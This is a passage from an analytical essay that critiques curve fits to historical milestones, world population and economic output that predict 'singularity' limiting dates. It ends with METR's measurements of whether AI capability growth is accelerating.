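Different ways of fitting a curve to the same twenty events give limiting dates 23 years apart. Three of the dates have passed. Grinchenko's had already passed when he published it, and he, like Korotayev, interpreted the limit as the start of a slowdown. If that interpretation is allowed, almost nothing can count against a fit, because either explosive change or a slowdown near the limit would be taken as confirming it.

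*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* also offers a mechanism: new things arise by combining existing ones, so every milestone multiplies the rate of later ones. The paper concedes, however, that no specific mechanism for these transitions is known. It further argues that the limit is an artefact of treating time as continuous. Its model, which steps from one milestone to the next, puts the next two in about 2045 and 2065, and the second is past the fitted limit. But the steps are 45, 30 and 20 years, each about 0.66 times the one before, and intervals that shrink by a constant ratio always have a finite sum. The milestones therefore converge on about 2103, so the stepwise model still has a limit, 45 years later than the fitted one.

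### Schmidhuber's halving lifetimes

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber built two series of milestones that converge on 2040. *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* describes the shorter one, which covers computing. It starts with the first mechanical calculator in 1623, followed by Charles Babbage's programmable machine two centuries later, the theory and first working computers of 1931 to 1941, and the World Wide Web in 1990. The intervals roughly halve, from 200 years to 100 to 50, which put the next revolution in 2015. In an earlier paper, *The New AI*, Schmidhuber expected the "2015 upheaval (if any)" to involve universal learning algorithms and programs resembling Gödel machines, which rewrite their own code once they can prove the change is useful. The AI advances of the mid-2010s came from deep neural networks trained on large datasets.

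The longer series covers all of human history, in lifetimes of 80 years.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | Some of the events |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,900 BCE | Modern humans spread out of Africa |
| 256 | 18,400 BCE | Bow and arrow |
| 128 | 8200 BCE | Agriculture |
| 64 | 3100 BCE | Writing |
| 32 | 520 BCE | Greek democracy and science |
| 16 | 760 | Printing in China |
| 8 | 1400 | Mongol Empire, Renaissance, Western printing, Reformation |
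| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, steam engines |
| 2 | 1880 | Electricity, modern medicine |
| 1 | 1960 | Commercial computers, spacecraft, DNA |
| ½ | 2000 | Personal computers, the Web |

Schmidhuber asks readers to allow each date an error of not much more than 10 percent, which is about 64 years either way for the entry at 1400. But that entry covers well over two hundred years, from the Mongol Empire at its largest in the late thirteenth century to the start of the Reformation in 1517. The intervals halve exactly by construction, and most centuries contain something worth listing, so the halving isn't a finding.

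In the paper *2006*, Schmidhuber (2007) extends a variant of the list into the future. He predicts that by about 2020 many computers will have "substantially more raw computing power than human brains". This extrapolates hardware speeds, and whether it proved correct depends on disputed estimates of what a brain computes. For 2030, he makes no prediction and only asks whether self-improving programs will set off a runaway evolution of superhuman minds. Neither entry tests the historical pattern. Schmidhuber is open about his own stake in the result. He was born in 1963, would like to see 2040, and doesn't expect to live long past it.

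### Modis's S-shaped curve

Modis draws the opposite conclusion from his own milestones. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, defines the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumes that all the milestones on the list are equally important. The complexity that a milestone adds is therefore

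ΔC = I/ΔT

where I is the shared importance and ΔT is the interval. This makes complexity another name for the arrival rate of milestones, since nobody measured it separately.

Modis plots these values against the milestones' numbers, in order, and fits two curves. The first, an exponential, implies that each interval is about 0.47 times the one before, with a limiting date of about 2021. The second is bell-shaped. It rises like the exponential, then peaks and falls, so the running total of complexity follows an S-curve. Modis compares this rise and fall to stirring cream into coffee, which is easy to describe before and after mixing but complicated in between. After the peak, the intervals between milestones get longer.

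*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) repeats the exercise with 14 milestones from human history only. The list starts with the domestication of fire and ends with AI, which Modis dates to 2023.

| Milestone after the Internet | Exponential, older list | S-curve, older list | S-curve, 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2009 | 2033 | 2023 (AI) |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 | 2052 |
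| Third | 2018 | 2146 | 2092 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2270 | 2163 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2515 | 2310 |
| Sixth | – | – | 2634 |

When Modis uses only the events that appear at least twice in his sources, his forecast milestones move from 2052, 2092 and 2163 to 2050, 2085 and 2142.

All five exponential dates have passed. In the earlier paper, Modis counted no milestone since the Internet comparable to it, DNA or nuclear energy, but in the later one he counts AI. One milestone in thirty years is a clear failure for a curve that predicted five by 2021 and an unlimited number soon after, and none of the other lists has faced as direct a test. The test's weakness is that Modis, who favours the S-curve, also judges the result, and he set no standard in advance for what would count. A compiler who wanted the exponential to succeed could nominate the smartphone of 2007 for the first date and the mRNA vaccines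 of 2020 for the fourth, and the method provides no way to settle the disagreement.

The S-curve forecast was also wrong. It put the next milestone 38 years after the Internet, and the exponential forecast put it 14 years after, but by Modis's own count it took 28 years.

More seriously, no interval has lengthened yet. Each of the thirteen intervals in the 2025 list is shorter than the one before it, and the last three are 55, 44 and 28 years. The shortening shows some sign of slowing, since the ratio of each interval to the one before averages about 0.45 over the whole list, and the last two ratios are 0.80 and 0.64. But the longer intervals forecast after 2023 come entirely from the choice of curve. If the average ratio held from now on, the limiting date would be about 2046. With the latest ratio it would be about 2072, and with Modis's curve there is none.

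The peak has also moved, from the Internet, the latest milestone in the older fit, to a point between the Internet and AI in the newer one. In both fits it falls at the end of the list.

Small choices about which milestones to include can decide which of the two curves fits better. On the older list, the curves fit about equally well except at the last point. The exponential predicts a milestone about 29 years after the 1950 cluster of nuclear energy, the transistor and DNA, but the next one on the list is the Internet, 45 years later. Adding the personal computer, at around 1979, would split that gap into 29 and 16 years, close to the 29 and 14 that the exponential predicts.

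By contrast, large changes to the early history make little difference. The older list dates *Homo sapiens* to 555,000 years ago and the domestication of fire to 325,000 years ago. The newer one reverses their order, with fire 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* 267,000 years ago. One version of the older list also swaps the dates of agriculture and of techniques for starting fire, which Korotayev traces to a misprint. As Modis says, the old and new results are largely compatible. He explains that every milestone before the Renaissance follows the same exponential trend, so only the last few affect the shape of the bell.

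### A list compiled in 1900

Kelly's objection can be made exact. Suppose that someone writing in year W lists events whose ages are A, Ar, Ar² and so on, with r below 1. These ages are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The first event happened in year W − A, the first interval is A − Ar, or A(1 − r), and the interval ratio is r. The formula for the limiting date then gives

T = (W − A) + A(1 − r)/(1 − r) = W

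If milestones are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale of years before the present, their dates converge on the year the list was written, whatever the age of the first milestone or the ratio between successive ages.

Here is a list that a European could have drawn up in 1900.

| Event | Date | Years before 1900 | Years to next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constantine legalizes Christianity | 313 | 1587 | 782 |
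| First Crusade | 1095 | 805 | 397 |
| Columbus reaches America | 1492 | 408 | 195 |
| Newton's *Principia* | 1687 | 213 | 113 |
| Volta's battery | 1800 | 100 | 51 |
| Telegraph cable under the English Channel | 1851 | 49 | 25 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 24 | 12 |
| Hertz demonstrates radio waves | 1888 | 12 | – |

The average interval ratio is 0.50. The last interval was 12 years, so the remaining intervals are 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, which add up to 12 years. The limiting date is 1900.

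These events are real, but they were chosen because their distances from 1900 roughly halve at each step. Such events were easy to find, and each would have seemed a reasonable choice at the time. Schmidhuber gives a similar example for a historian in 1525. Western printing began around 1444, Europeans reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation followed after another 24. Continuing to halve the intervals puts the end of history at about 1540.

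Korotayev's earliest example of a limiting date calculated from human history comes from the American historian Henry Adams. In 1909, Adams got 1921 from one version of his calculation and 2025 from another. The first date is twelve years after the time of writing, as the objection predicts, but the second is close to Korotayev's own limits. Because the two dates are about a century apart, the example can't settle much.

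### Memory, merging and Modis's reply

A list of milestones can seem to accelerate towards the present even if nobody chose the events to fit that pattern. Schmidhuber suggests that people may devote equal memory, and societies equal space in their history books, to stretches of the past that double in length as they recede. The period from two to four lifetimes ago would get as much space as the period from one to two. Only a few events from each stretch would be remembered, so they would be about evenly spaced in logarithmic time and seem to come faster towards the present. He thinks this may explain why people in every age have announced that the end was close. He adds that the historians Kurzweil relies on are all contemporary and presumably share the same bias.

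Knowledge of the past also changes. A list written in 1900 could not have started with the Big Bang. Schmidhuber notes in *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022) that this event, now essential to any such history, was unknown until a few decades ago.

Modis raised the memory objection himself in 2012, despite what he describes as an editor's vehement protests. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether people in a thousand years would know what either was. He acknowledged that there might be no acceleration at all. In his 2025 paper he replies that a handful of milestones of the highest importance, chosen from 700,000 years, should remain milestones as time passes. He adds that his forecasts depend mostly on the six latest milestones, from the Renaissance onward, and that people are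 unlikely to have forgotten an event of the highest importance from so short a period.

That is a fair answer to forgetting, and the two lists support it. Both have the same milestones from the Renaissance to the Internet, although the same person compiled both and reused some of the sources. It is a weaker answer to the merging of events into one milestone, which has the same effect. The eleventh milestone on the 2025 list combines nineteen events, among them electricity, radio, the telephone, television, the car, the airplane, Einstein's work and the First World War. A compiler in 1900 would have counted the telephone and radio waves separately, but the 2025 list puts them in one entry while giving separate entries to the Internet and AI, which are 28 years apart.

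Modis's way of forming the clusters also pushes the data towards the pattern he is testing for. He sorts 128 events into time bins that widen geometrically towards the past, and takes the milestone dates from the peaks or from the averages within bins. He chose these bins to fit a long history onto one chart, but they are evenly spaced in logarithmic time, so dates taken from them will tend to be too.

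*The Evolution and Development of the Universe* (2009) fits accelerating series to the dates of evolutionary events and considers whether the pattern is a "perspective" bias from looking back at the fossil record from the present. It concludes that this bias could not account for the pattern. It also reports lineages that decelerate, which a bias towards the recent past would not easily produce. Didier Sornette suggested another possibility to the researchers, that older records are missing more events. The work leaves open whether the pattern is systematic.

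### What a fair test would need

Before looking at any dates, the compiler would have to set rules for how big an event must be, when one cluster ends and another begins, and whether to use the date of a discovery or of its effects. Modis uses the date when society began to feel the impact, which helps to put AI in 2023. The people applying the rules should not know what the list is for. If two groups applied the same rules separately, comparing their results would show how much the limiting date depends on who chooses the events. Modis took a step in this direction by emailing more than 100 Nobel laureates, but the contributors he names for individual milestones saw his existing list and suggested only one or two additions each.

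A sharper test would be to take universal histories and encyclopedias from 1700, 1800 and 1900, extract the major events from each by the same rule, and fit a limiting date to each list. The limiting dates should all fall near the same point in this century if history really is converging, but near each book's own year of publication if the pattern comes from memory. The 1900 example shows that the second result is possible, but not that historians of the time would have produced it.

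Another approach is to count things recorded as they happened, such as patents. Patents are imperfect because they differ enormously in importance and the law decides what qualifies, but historians don't choose them in hindsight. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* includes US patents as a separate dataset and finds that their number has grown roughly exponentially since about 1860, which gives no limiting date.

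## Population and economic growth series fitted to a limiting date

World population is a better test of the limiting-date claim than a list of milestones, because nobody has to choose which events count. The most famous curve fitted to it reached its limiting date, when the predicted population becomes infinite, on Friday, 13 November 2026. DeGeurin (2026) reported a month earlier, in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, that the actual population was about 8.3 billion.

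### The doomsday equation

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, started from the simplest equation for a growing population:

dN/dt = aN

N is the population and a is the birth rate minus the death rate. Biologists usually let a fall as N rises, because crowded animals compete for food, and the population then levels off along an S-curve, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. The three authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, thought people were different because they communicate. A large population can act as a coalition against nature, so more people might mean better living conditions. They therefore let a rise with N:

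a = a₀N^(1/k)

Putting this into the first equation and integrating gives

N = K/(T − t)ᵏ

where T is the limiting date, which the paper calls "doomsday". If k is exactly 1, this is the simple hyperbola.

To find the constants, the authors collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and threw out any that seemed to be copied from one another. The best fit was

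- T = 2026.87, give or take 5.50 years
- K = 179 billion, give or take 14 billion
- k = 0.990, give or take 0.009

The estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve. The error on T runs from spring 2021 to spring 2032, so the equation could not be used to determine the year, let alone the day. The 0.87 in T corresponds to mid-November, but the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the 13th was chosen as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

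Because k is so close to 1, each doubling uses up about half of the time left, as on the simple hyperbola. The exact doubling time is

(1 − 2^(−1/k)) × (T − t), or about 0.50 × (T − t)

The paper prints 0.445 as the coefficient, but its own general formula gives 0.50 when k is 0.990.

| Date | Years left | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 1960 | 66.87 | 34 years |
| Start of 2016 | 10.87 | 5.5 years |
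| End of 2025 | 0.87 | 5 months |

*Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the rounder figures of 30 years, five years and six months.

The paper also estimates how closely people in earlier centuries could have predicted the date with the same equation and the population figures available to them. Charlemagne could have come within 300 years, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. These errors are roughly a seventh to a quarter of the time that was left. If these results are right, the population curve passes a test that has never been applied to the lists of milestones, because its limiting date stayed roughly the same whenever the forecast was made. The paper reports only the results, not the population figures each ruler would have had.

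### When the curve failed

The equation did well at first. The middle column below comes from the fitted constants.

| Middle of | Equation, billions | Actual, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1993 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2016 | 18 | 7.5 |
| 2022 | 42 | 8.0 |

For three decades, the world's population was larger than the doomsday equation predicted. According to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026), conventional demographic forecasts were repeatedly too low in the 1960s and 1970s, and the equation's hyperbola was more accurate.

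The anniversary prompted several retrospectives, including Javier Birchenall's *Demographic "doomsday" misses the mark* in Science. Writers disagree about when the equation stopped working. According to TechSpot, which links to Birchenall's article, it tracked the population closely until the late 1970s. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that its accuracy began to falter around 1993. Scott Alexander wrote in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) that population left the hyperbolic path in 1961.

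Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure total population or its growth rate. The equation predicts both. Its growth rate is 0.99/(T − t), which was 1.5% a year in 1960 and should have reached 1.9% in 1975 and 3% in 1993. Actual growth was already above 2% in the 1960s, faster than the equation required, but it peaked in that decade and then declined. By the mid-1970s it was below the predicted rate, but the earlier, faster growth kept the total above the curve for nearly twenty more years. In 1990 the total still matched the forecast closely, even though growth had been slowing since the 1960s.

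The doubling times follow the same pattern. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) gives the dates when the population reached one, two, four and eight billion.

| Doubling | Time taken |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 billion, reached in 1805 | over 300 years |
| 1 to 2 billion, reached in 1926 | 121 years |
| 2 to 4 billion, reached in 1974 | 48 years |
| 4 to 8 billion, reached in 2022 | 48 years |

The ratio of each population doubling time to the one before it was about 0.4 twice in a row and then 1. An extrapolation made in 1974 using the 0.4 ratio would have put world population at eight billion in 1993 and the limiting date at 2006.

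Hart reports that women had five children on average in 1960 and have 2.2 now, and that annual births have fallen from 32 to 16 per thousand people. Cohen complains that von Foerster didn't allow for people choosing smaller families. That is a little unfair, because the paper ends by calling for smaller families. It proposes a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady, and calculates that it would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to just over two children per family. It mentions legislation and heavy taxes on large families as ways to do this. Von Foerster and his coauthors didn't foresee that the birth rate would halve in most of the world without such measures.

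The fall has continued since. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reports an analysis finding that humanity is probably now below replacement fertility. *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2026) finds the recent decline concentrated in low- and middle-income countries and attributes it to modern life making childlessness cheap and a third child more expensive. Hart cites a projection that the population will peak at 10.3 billion towards the end of the century.

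The curve would have failed even if families had stayed large. It implied worldwide growth of 4% a year by 2002, about as fast as any country has grown through births alone (Kenya came close around 1980). By the end of 2025, it implied that the population would double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy.

### Was it a forecast?

Luis Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him, says it was tongue-in-cheek. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), he objects that Birchenall's article overlooks this. According to Rocha, von Foerster wanted to show that no fixed model could work and that people should curb population growth before the planet's limits did. Von Foerster was a leader in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves, and Rocha thinks the larger lesson was that past data can't predict a system that adapts.

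MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers and is less sure. *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (MacEachern, 2026) describes a man who had trained as a magician and never broke character. He answered critics in Science with spirited defences of the article, then never wrote about human population again. An early draft had humanity "choke" to death, which he and his co-authors changed to being squeezed. When Science forwarded a letter that seemed hostile, von Foerster wrote a withering reply, then had to revise it hurriedly when he learned that the letter was itself a joke. But he also replied seriously and sympathetically to a pregnant woman in Nova Scotia who wanted women to be free to limit their families, and promised to use what influence he had.

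"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" is both playful and serious. It extends the curve backwards for fun and puts the first human, a population of one, 200 billion years ago, several times any estimate of the universe's age known at the time. A few lines earlier it says that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years". The subtitle makes the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two thousand years. Taken literally, a conditional forecast like that can't be wrong, but this is a weak defense because it would excuse any fitted curve. The paper is best read as predicting that growth would keep accelerating unless someone intervened, rather than that the population would actually become infinite. That prediction proved wrong within about fifteen years.

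### More people, more ideas, more people

The 1960 paper assumed that larger populations grow faster and explained this only with the idea of a coalition. The economist Michael Kremer supplied a proper mechanism in his 1993 paper *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990*.

Kremer's model has three steps. Output Y depends on technology A and on the number of people N, who work a fixed amount of land:

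Y = AN^α, with α below 1

Because land is fixed, each extra person adds less output than the one before, so income per person falls as the population grows. The second step, from the economist Thomas Malthus, is that people with more than they need to live on have more surviving children, so the population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence level. The level of technology therefore determines the size of the population. If α is two-thirds, for example, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people at the same income per person.

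The third step is about where technology comes from. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of a useful idea, and that everyone can use an idea once someone has had it. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas, and A grows at a rate proportional to N:

(dA/dt)/A = gN

Since N moves with A, the population also grows at a rate proportional to its own size:

(dN/dt)/N = gN/(1 − α)

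This is the doomsday equation with k equal to 1.

Kremer first tested the model by plotting the growth rate of world population against its size, using estimates going back a million years. The growth rate rose by about half a percentage point for every extra billion people, and a straight line fitted the data well. The second test compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the ice age: Eurasia and Africa, the Americas, Australia, and Tasmania. They presumably had similar technology when they were cut off, so the model predicts that regions with more land, and therefore more people, would be more advanced by the time European ships reconnected them around 1500. Population density, which Kremer used as a proxy for technology, was roughly five people per square kilometre in the Old World, 0.4 in the Americas and 0.03 in Australia. Tasmania's people had the simplest tools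 of the four populations.

The geographical test is the more persuasive of the two because it doesn't depend on timing. It has very few cases, though, and the regions also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

The first test fits recent data poorly. At half a percentage point per billion people, today's population should be growing by more than 4% a year, but it is growing by less than 1%. TechSpot reports that adding United Nations figures up to 2023 weakens the link between population size and growth. The added years are a tiny part of the million-year series, but they count heavily because they contain all the largest populations. The fuller version of Kremer's model already includes an end to hyperbolic population growth, because it lets people have fewer children once they are rich enough.

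### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson, who had objected to Yudkowsky's halving series, modeled two million years of estimated world output as a few periods of steady exponential growth with fairly sudden jumps between them.

| Mode | Doubling time of world output | Speed compared with the last mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | – |
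| Farming | 909 years | 246 times faster |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times faster |

If a fourth mode began with a jump as large as one of the earlier two, world output would double every 9 to 16 days. Hanson also found that output had grown by a factor of a few hundred in each mode before the next took over, which suggested that a fourth could begin within a century. He called this suggestion weak, and it is, because it predicts a third jump from only two earlier ones.

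The 6.3-year doubling time corresponds to growth of about 11.6% a year, which the world economy has never achieved. It comes from the fitted model, in which industry had not yet fully replaced farming, so growth still had some way to rise. At the 3% a year seen in recent decades, world output doubles in about 23 years. That makes industry only about 39 times faster than farming, and another jump of that size would give a doubling time of seven months. Seven months is still extraordinary, but it is some fifteen to twenty-five times longer than the first answer, which comes from the same argument.

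In Hanson's model, growth is steady within each mode, so the model fits the steady growth since 1960 better than the hyperbola does. However, it gives no limiting date and hardly any warning of the next mode, because the growth rate of one mode doesn't show when the next will begin.

### Roodman's explosion dates

David Roodman, an economist at Open Philanthropy, went back to a single accelerating curve but added chance. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, studied gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE onward. The core of the model is

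dY/dt = sY^(1+B)

plus random shocks, whose size Roodman estimated along with everything else. B measures how strongly growth rises with the size of the economy. It would be 0 for an exponential and 1 for the simple hyperbola, and the estimate was about 0.55. With that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%, which makes the interval ratio between doublings 0.68.

Because of the shocks, the model produces a spread of futures instead of one limiting date. In half of them, output becomes infinite by 2047. Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson gives 2043 as the median year for growth to reach 30% in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*. In the abstract of a reworked analysis, Roodman (2026) still reports a median of 2047 and calls an explosion "all but inevitable" according to the fit.

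The model's median date of 2047 depends on growth soon returning to a trend that it has been below for decades. On a smooth curve of this kind, the time left until the limit is 1/(B × growth rate). For the limit to fall in 2047, the economy would have to have been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019, about twice the actual rate. Starting the same curve from 3% would move the limit to about 2080.

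Roodman (2026) reports that most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of what the model predicted for them. If the predicted spreads were right, only a fifth of the observations should fall in that range, so the spreads seem too wide. One possible reason is that the ancient part of the series is smoother than the actual history, because scholars reconstructed it from sparse evidence and filled the gaps with gradual change.

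Roodman doesn't present 2047 as a prediction to plan around. He concludes in his 2020 article on Open Philanthropy's site that any system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable and could end in collapse as well as explosion. According to the 2026 paper, economic theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth, which is a good argument against treating 3% a year forever as the natural default.

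### The trouble with ancient numbers

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, examined the whole argument in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) and found little support for it.

One objection is that the early data are unreliable. Population estimates for the centuries before about 1500 are often little better than guesses, and output estimates are worse, because for most of history they multiply a guessed population by an assumed income per person. TechSpot notes that early population figures draw on limited archaeology and on assumptions about technology, land use and density. This creates a circularity, because if a scholar assumes that better farming supported more people and fills in the numbers accordingly, a regression on those numbers will show that technology and population rose together.

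Garfinkel also objected that a few separate jumps in the growth rate fit the reliable evidence at least as well as continuous acceleration does. The hyperbola requires growth to have sped up during the farming era, so that it was faster in 1000 CE than in 1000 BCE. The industrial revolution alone can't establish that, because it was a single very large rise in the growth rate, yet Garfinkel argued that it supplies much of the statistical support for the curve. Without it, the older figures are too poor to distinguish steady acceleration from a constant growth rate that jumped once.

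Alexander's essay takes the opposite view, much of which it credits to a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. On a log-log plot of the world economy's doubling time against the number of years before 2020, the points follow a straight line until about 1960, with no visible break at the industrial revolution. On this reading, the industrial revolution was when technology began to improve faster than people could have children, so growth raised incomes instead of population, while the growth of total output kept accelerating as before.

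A reader objected, much as Kelly had to Kurzweil's chart, that the choice of 2020 is arbitrary. Replacing it with 2050 or 2100 bunches the last points together, so that a straight line passes close to all of them and the break at 1960 nearly disappears. The reader also noticed that the graph leaves out some periods, including every one in which output shrank. The answer was another graph, by Christiano, which plots doubling time against the size of the economy and so needs no reference year. It shows the same pattern. This resolves the objection about the reference year but not Garfinkel's complaint, since both graphs use the same figures for ancient times.

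Existing data probably can't settle the dispute over the shape of the curve before 1700. The dispute matters less than it seems to, because both sides agree that growth is much faster now than it was under farming and that it hasn't been accelerating lately.

### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, who won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, asked what the modern economy would look like if a singularity were approaching, and did not consider the deep past. His paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* first appeared in 2015, and the final version followed in 2021.

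Whether computing can speed up overall economic growth depends on how easily information can replace everything else. Computing gets cheaper much faster than haircuts or houses do. If people and firms can readily substitute it for more expensive things, computing takes over more and more of the economy, and overall growth rises towards the growth rate of computing. If they can't, the slower parts of the economy hold back growth and take up most of the spending. Nordhaus derived seven tests from this and applied them mainly to US data.

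| Sign of an approaching singularity | Found? |
|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards the information goods that are getting cheaper | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No |
| Capital's share of national income rises | Yes, slowly |
| Capital goods get cheaper at an increasing rate | No |
| Capital rises relative to output | No |
| Information technology makes up a growing share of capital | Yes |
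| Wage growth speeds up | No |

Two of the seven tests were positive, but both trends were slow enough that Nordhaus put any crossing point many decades away. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

These are the best tests in this literature, because Nordhaus derived them from a mechanism and any of them could have gone either way. Their weakness is that the data end before the AI systems of the 2020s, and most of the signs would appear only once machines were already doing a large share of the economy's work. A failed test in 2015 shows that an explosion hadn't begun, but it is only weak evidence about 2035.

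### Growth since 1960

More recent output figures don't show an acceleration either. World output grew by more than 5% a year in the 1960s, about 4% in the 1970s, and about 3% in each decade since and again from 2023 to 2025. Labour productivity in the United States grew faster in those last three years than in the 2010s, but no faster than in the decade after 1995, when firms were adopting computers and the Internet.

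Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per person in the richest countries has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. Proponents of hyperbolic growth have to explain why telephones, antibiotics and computers did not raise that rate.

### Whether AI could restore the loop

Alexander's explanation is that Kremer's link between wealth and population growth broke after about 1960. Richer countries had fewer children, so extra wealth no longer produced extra inventors. Wealth could still pay for a larger share of the existing population to become researchers, but that share can't grow forever, and discoveries get harder once the easy ones have been made.

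AI might restore the link between output and the number of researchers, if companies can buy computers that do research instead of waiting twenty years for children to grow up. In the simplest case, where the number of AI researchers is proportional to output and ideas don't get harder to find, the growth rate of output is again proportional to its size. This is the doomsday equation with output, Y, in place of population, N.

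Davidson makes the same argument with standard growth theory. In the most plausible models, new ideas take more and more effort to find, so even constant growth requires a growing number of people looking for them. These models are consistent with growth having failed to rise since 1880. They also predict faster-than-exponential growth if more output leads to more people, or to machines that can do their work. The theory's strength is that it covers ten thousand years of acceleration, the steady period after it, and a possible return to acceleration. But this also means that the steady period can't count as evidence against the theory, and the data are worst for the ancient acceleration.

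If the loop broke around 1960, then 2026, 2047 and every other limit taken from the old curve no longer apply, because they all assume that it never broke. Supporters of the argument don't always draw this conclusion. The loop restarts when AI can do research in bulk, and long-run history can't show when that will be. If it happens in 2050 with the world economy growing at 3%, the simple hyperbola would reach its limit in about 2083, and a curve with Roodman's exponent in about 2111. Both dates would come much sooner if AI added the equivalent of millions of researchers in its first few years, because the growth rate would jump at once instead of climbing from 3%.

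## Measurements of whether AI progress is speeding up

Long-run history can't show whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. Direct measurements of AI might, because several groups now give each new model the same tests and plot the results over time. Most of these plots show faster progress than a few years ago. They point to a limiting date only if the rate of progress is still rising, rather than having risen once.

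### One speed-up or a continuing one

Suppose an AI ability doubles every seven months and then, after a breakthrough, every four. Progress has sped up, but if the doubling time stays at four months, growth is still exponential and does not reach infinity by any date. For that to happen, the doubling time would have to keep falling, and fall fast enough.

Growth with a constant doubling time looks much like growth with a shrinking one at first. In this invented example, the doubling time starts at four months in both columns. It stays at four months in one column, while in the other each doubling takes 10% less time than the last (an interval ratio of 0.9).

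| Time since the start | Constant doubling time | Interval ratio of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8-fold growth | 10.4-fold growth |
| 2 years | 64-fold | 415-fold |
| 40 months | 1,024-fold | infinite |

After a year the two differ by about 30%, which is smaller than the uncertainty in most measurements of AI.

A test score measures how capable a model is at one moment. Estimating a rate of progress takes scores from several dates, and showing that progress has sped up takes rates from at least two periods. Showing that the rate is still rising takes at least three periods, and so far the faster period has lasted only a year or two.

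### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known series of measurements comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools for acting on a computer, then makes six separate attempts at each task. For each agent, METR fits a curve of roughly this form:

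chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, b sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and agents usually finish several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes in METR's original estimate. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

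A model's time horizon could also become infinite without the model becoming infinitely capable, as with the mean time between failures in Ord's example. A model that completed half of the tasks at every length would have no finite 50% horizon. A limiting date for time horizons would therefore be a much weaker result than a limiting date for intelligence.

### From seven months to four

In 2025, METR's first paper on the subject found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend starts.

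| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

(The first figure in the right-hand column uses the old estimates for models before 2023, which METR didn't retest.)

A single change of rate could produce the fall in doubling time shown in the right-hand column, from six and a half months to just over four to just under three, because the three periods overlap. If the horizon had doubled once a year through 2023 and every three months in 2024 and 2025, the average doubling time would be 6.5 months from 2019, 4.0 months from 2023 and 3.0 months from 2024. These figures are close to METR's.

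Part of the shortening comes from a change in METR's task set, which reduced the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. On the new tasks, the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, making the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks are better overall but probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

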